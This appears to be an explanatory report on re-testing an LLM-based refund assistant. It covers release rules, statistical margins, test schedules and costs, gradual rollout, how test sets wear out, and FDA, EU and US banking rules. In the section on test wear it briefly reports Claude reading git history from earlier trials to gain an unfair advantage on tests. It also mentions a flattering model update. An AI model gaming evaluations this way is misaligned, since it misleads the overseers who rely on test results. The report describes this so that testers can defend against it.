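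A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the chance that the new version is worse, which is closer to what a manager wants to know. If we assume that every possible balance between breaks and repairs is equally plausible before seeing the data, that chance is 92% after 12 breaks and 6 repairs, and 99% after 6 breaks and no repairs. The 92% sounds much more worrying than the *p*-value of 0.24 from the same data, but it depends on the starting assumption. It would be too high if nine in ten of the shop's past prompt changes had made no difference.

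### A release rule

The shop can combine these methods into a rule that it writes down before it sees any results:

1. List the cases that must never fail, such as those that test whether the assistant reveals another customer's address. For everything else, set a margin for the whole set and for each important slice.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases at about the same time, with the same grader and at least three trials per case.
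3. Stop the release if the new version fails any trial of a must-never-fail case.
4. Elsewhere, release only if the data rule out a drop larger than the margin.
5. Have a person read every response whose verdict changed, including the repairs, without knowing which version wrote it.
6. If the evidence falls short, keep the old version. Test the next attempt on some fresh cases, because the team has now seen the results on these.

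A rule that allowed no new failures would block nearly every release, because some verdicts change by chance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which describes a system for credit decisions, therefore lets a new version fail up to 0.5% of the cases the old one got right. The new version must also show a statistically clear improvement on the kind of error that prompted the change.

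Doubtful versions can also be sent to a person for review, as *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) does, instead of being released or refused automatically. In simulations with a three-point margin, its cautious setting blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of versions that had no real change, so a team using it would have to set aside time for false alarms.

A margin can also save work. *TAME* (2026) compared rules for accepting automatic edits to a prompt, using deliberately small samples. Accepting every edit that scored higher led to 12 accepted edits per run, 45% of which brought no gain. In 7 of 10 runs, performance at some point fell more than 2 points below an earlier level. Requiring an improvement of at least one standard error prevented such falls and produced about the same overall gain with a third as many edits.

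Reading the changed responses is quick, since even the 12-to-6 result involves only 18 cases. Sometimes the reader will find that the grader made a mistake or that the old version passed by luck. To check for luck, the shop can run a broken case ten more times on both versions. It should not count the original trials, because it picked the case for having gone badly in them. If the old version passes all ten and the new one passes two, the case has really got worse, whatever the overall *p*-value.

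## When should the tests be re-run, and how are they kept useful?

The shop's release rule requires running each of its 200 test cases at least three times on both the old and new versions. At 20 cents a trial, that costs at least $240. This is reasonable before a release, but a developer who edits the system prompt ten times a week won't want to pay that much, or wait for the results, after every edit. The shop therefore needs a small test set for everyday edits as well as the full one.

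### A working schedule

The frequencies here are invented, but they are realistic for a small team:

| When | What the shop runs | Cost per run | Runs per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every edit to the prompt, settings or code | 30 cases, once each | $6 | 520 | $3,120 |
| Before a release, and after any change of model, policy or search index | 200 cases, three times each, on both versions | $240 | 24 | $5,760 |
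| Every night | The same 30 cases, once each | $6 | 365 | $2,190 |

The trials cost $11,070 a year. If someone spends four hours a week reading responses and updating cases, at $50 an hour, that adds $10,400.

The small set should contain the cases that must never fail, some past failures that have since been fixed, and a few typical requests. Programs should grade most of them so that developers get results within minutes. The nightly run is meant to catch unannounced changes, such as a provider updating the model behind an undated name. If it reveals a problem, the shop can run the full set and compare the results with those it stored at the last release.

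In a training guide for teams that use Claude Code, Anthropic suggests a similar schedule. A team collects 20 to 50 real tasks and runs them every night and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions. In the guide's example, an insurer instructs its agent not to log full responses from a claims system. Somebody deletes that line to shorten the instructions file, because another safeguard already keeps fields labelled as personal data out of the logs. But one unlabelled field contains a customer's name and phone number, so the test fails and the line goes back in before the change takes effect.

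That example requires every test to pass, which will cause false alarms if cases sometimes fail by chance. If each of 50 cases passes 99% of the time, about 40% of runs will include at least one failure (1 − 0.99^50). With the shop's 30 cases, about 26% of runs would. The shop can avoid most of these alarms by re-running a failed case several times before blocking an edit, except for cases that must never fail.

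*AI Evals* recommends deciding how often to run each test by its cost, whether anything still fails it, and how much harm a missed failure would do. A program that checks whether a record was saved correctly can run on every change, even if it always passes. An expensive model judge that passes everything might run once every two weeks. But if that judge checks for disclosures of confidential information, it should run before every release.

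### Gradual release and monitoring

Even the full set covers only requests that the shop thought to include. A gradual release tests the new version on other requests while limiting the damage it can do. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes starting with a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes real requests but nobody acts on its output. For the refund assistant, this costs another 20 cents per request and exposes no customers to the new version's mistakes. It works well only for first replies, because the customer's later messages respond to what the old version wrote.

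Next, the assistant could draft refunds for staff to approve. Abbas and colleagues suggest something similar for customer support, where an assistant may write the explanation of a refund but can't pay it without a separate check. After that, the shop could use the new version for 5% of customers and decide in advance what would end the trial.

If the shop gets 10,000 requests a month, the new version's 5% share is 500. If wrong payments jumped from 2% to 10%, there would be about 12 in the first week instead of 2, and the shop would probably notice. A fall in the overall pass rate from 91% to 88% is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the shop would need to grade about 1,640 requests from each version, which would take more than three months. The new version would also get only about ten pattern-breaking requests a month, while the test set has 60. Gradual release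 is therefore good at catching large, unexpected faults, but it can't replace the test set for rare cases.

The shop still needs to monitor the new version once everyone has it. Zhou suggests re-running selected tests on the live system and tracking user feedback, how often the system refuses requests, and what kinds of request arrive. The shop could also watch for rejected payments and for customers who write again within a week. Anthropic points out that with monitoring, problems reach users before the team sees them, and that real requests don't come with correct answers to check against.

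### How a test set wears out

Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards. None of its 200 test cases mentions them, so its score will stay the same however badly the assistant handles questions about them. To catch gaps like this, the shop needs to keep reading new conversations. *AI Evals* recommends reading 10 to 20 a week, plus at least 100 in a larger review, which teams typically hold every two to four weeks. It also recommends a review after any incident or sudden rise in complaints. The shop can turn new kinds of request into test cases and use the randomly chosen conversations in each sample to update its estimates of how common each slice is.

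Reference answers also go out of date, as with the broken vase. If the shop records the source of each answer, it can correct all the affected cases on the day a policy changes.

Developers also tune the system to the test cases, usually without meaning to. When they edit the prompt until a failed case passes, the score tends to improve more than the service does. To check for this, the shop can hide some cases from the people who edit the prompt. Suppose it hides 60 of the 200 at random, and the assistant starts at 68% on both groups. Three months later, it scores 85% on the visible cases and 74% on the hidden ones. The hidden score is the better guide to how much the assistant has improved. With only 60 hidden cases, the 11-point gap could still be chance, but a 20-point gap almost certainly wouldn't be.

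The hidden cases also become less useful over time, because developers learn a little about them every time they see the score. The shop should use them only before releases, have someone other than the developers read the responses, and replace some of the cases every few months.

Test cases may also end up in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the public web, which can include published tests and their answers. As the riddle experiment showed, a model that has memorized a question can do well on it and badly on a slightly altered version. The shop can reduce this risk by never publishing its cases and by checking whether its provider trains on customers' data. It can also rewrite some old cases with new names, amounts and wording. If the assistant does clearly worse on the rewritten cases, it may have memorized the originals.

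Agents can come across answers during a test. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a record of changes to files) from previous trials, so every trial should start from a clean copy that contains neither the tests nor earlier results.

A test set also becomes less useful once the system passes all of it, because it can then show a decline but not an improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding task and missed its gains on longer, more complex work, so the company built new ones.

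Anthropic recommends moving solved hard cases into the regression tests, where the pass rate should be close to 100%, and writing harder ones to measure progress. *AI Evals* more readily recommends retiring tests that always pass, especially those that need a model judge. It makes sense for the shop to keep solved cases in the full set but run only the most important ones every night. The shop shouldn't delete them all, because a new model can fail cases the old one always passed.

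Renewing the test set makes scores from different years hard to compare. The shop can number each version of the set and run the current assistant on both the old and new versions when it switches. Suppose the assistant scores 82% on version 1 and 70% on the harder version 2. If next month's assistant scores 74% on version 2, it has gained 4 points, even though its score is below the old 82%. The shop shouldn't add those 4 points to the 82%, because a gain on hard cases may be larger or smaller than the gain on easy ones. The shop can also keep a core of 50 cases unchanged from year to year. For longer periods, *AI Evals* suggests also tracking business measures such as how many customers leave.

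### Do test sets repay their cost?

Some successful products began without a test set. Anthropic developed Claude Code quickly at first, using feedback from its staff and outside users. It added tests later, starting with narrow areas such as concise writing and file edits.

That history supports the sceptics, who would rather rely on daily use, experiments and monitoring. People who use a product all day notice faults that nobody thought to test for. An A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions, can measure whether people finish what they came to do. Test sets also take a lot of work. Husain and Shankar, who sell a course on the subject, report in *AI Evals* that they spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. They say most of that effort should go into understanding failures, work that a team without a test set would also have to do.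 Anthropic accepts that tests can create false confidence if they don't match real use.

The main argument for test sets is that they can find a fault before it reaches users, and can repeat exactly the same cases on every version. Anthropic says that teams without them face weeks of testing when a new model comes out, while teams with them can upgrade in days. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no measurements. Past failures are also inconclusive. OpenAI's flattering update did well in both formal tests and an A/B test, and neither automated tests nor daily use by staff revealed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful.

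Daily use probably works best as a test when a system's developers resemble its users. Anthropic's programmers can use Claude Code for their own work, so they are likely to notice when it gets worse. The shop's staff don't regularly request refunds themselves, so they are less likely to notice errors, and customers who are refunded too much rarely report it.

The shop can estimate whether its tests are worth their cost of about $21,500 a year. Suppose a bad edit lowers the pass rate on pattern-breaking requests from 40% to 20%. At 10,000 requests a month, this costs an extra $6,000 a month, so the tests repay their cost if they prevent about three and a half months of such damage each year. If monitoring would have found each fault within a week, the tests would have to prevent 15 faults a year, which seems unlikely. But monitoring would probably take much longer, because a random sample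 of 20 conversations a week has only a 33% chance of including a pattern-breaking request. A shop with a tenth of the traffic would find the cost harder to justify, and might do better with the small set and regular reading.

Anthropic and *AI Evals* also disagree about when to write the tests. Anthropic recommends writing them before building a feature, because this forces a team to decide what the feature should do. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail. They make an exception for definite rules, such as never mentioning competitors. The refund assistant needs both approaches, because the shop can decide in advance which payments are right, but not everything that makes a reply clear.

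### What the rules require

Some industries have rules about re-testing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorise a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. This is a burden for manufacturers that want to retrain an AI model regularly. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains the alternative, a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

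The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their effects. The December 2024 version gives a hypothetical example in which a manufacturer wants to retrain intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The goal is to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms and limits how far sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, may fall below that of the original device.

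The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 920 of 1,000 emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. Here are two possible results, using the formula for non-inferiority from the shop's release rule:

| | First retrained model | Second retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies newly missed | 30 | 55 |
| Emergencies newly detected | 22 | 30 |
| Measured drop in sensitivity | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
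| Largest drop not ruled out | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Within the 3-point margin? | Yes | Not shown |

If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the first model under the plan. It then has to update the device's labelling, tell users about the change and record it. The second model's measured drop is less than 3 points, but the data don't rule out a drop of more than 3, so the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the model out of use. In another version of the example, retraining also lets the software predict instability before it begins. The plan doesn't cover that claim, so the manufacturer must submit a new application to make it.

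The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. This prevents small declines from adding up. If three updates each lose 2 points, each stays within 3 points of the version before it, but the last is 6 points worse than the original. The refund shop should make the same comparison. The FDA also wants developers to have no access to the test data, and asks manufacturers who reuse it how they will avoid learning too much about it.

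Although the guidance isn't binding, a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will generally be breaking the law by selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, they need a new one after any "substantial modification". *Recital 128* describes this as a change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in its intended purpose. Replacing a language model could therefore count, while fixing a typo in the prompt probably wouldn't. As with the FDA's plans, systems that continue to learn in use don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned in advance and the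 original assessment covered.

The EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An ordinary refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

American banks have guidance but no equivalent rule. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, advises banks to validate a model before its first use and monitor it afterwards. How often they validate it again depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance also advises banks to validate models they buy from vendors. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely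 for not following it, although they can act against unsafe practices.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not a customer-service assistant built on a language model. Banks have to set their own controls for the excluded systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. The request won't impose new rules, as The Financial Express notes in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

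The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. Any organisation can use this voluntary framework, but it doesn't set a schedule or a pass rate, so the refund shop would still have to choose its own.
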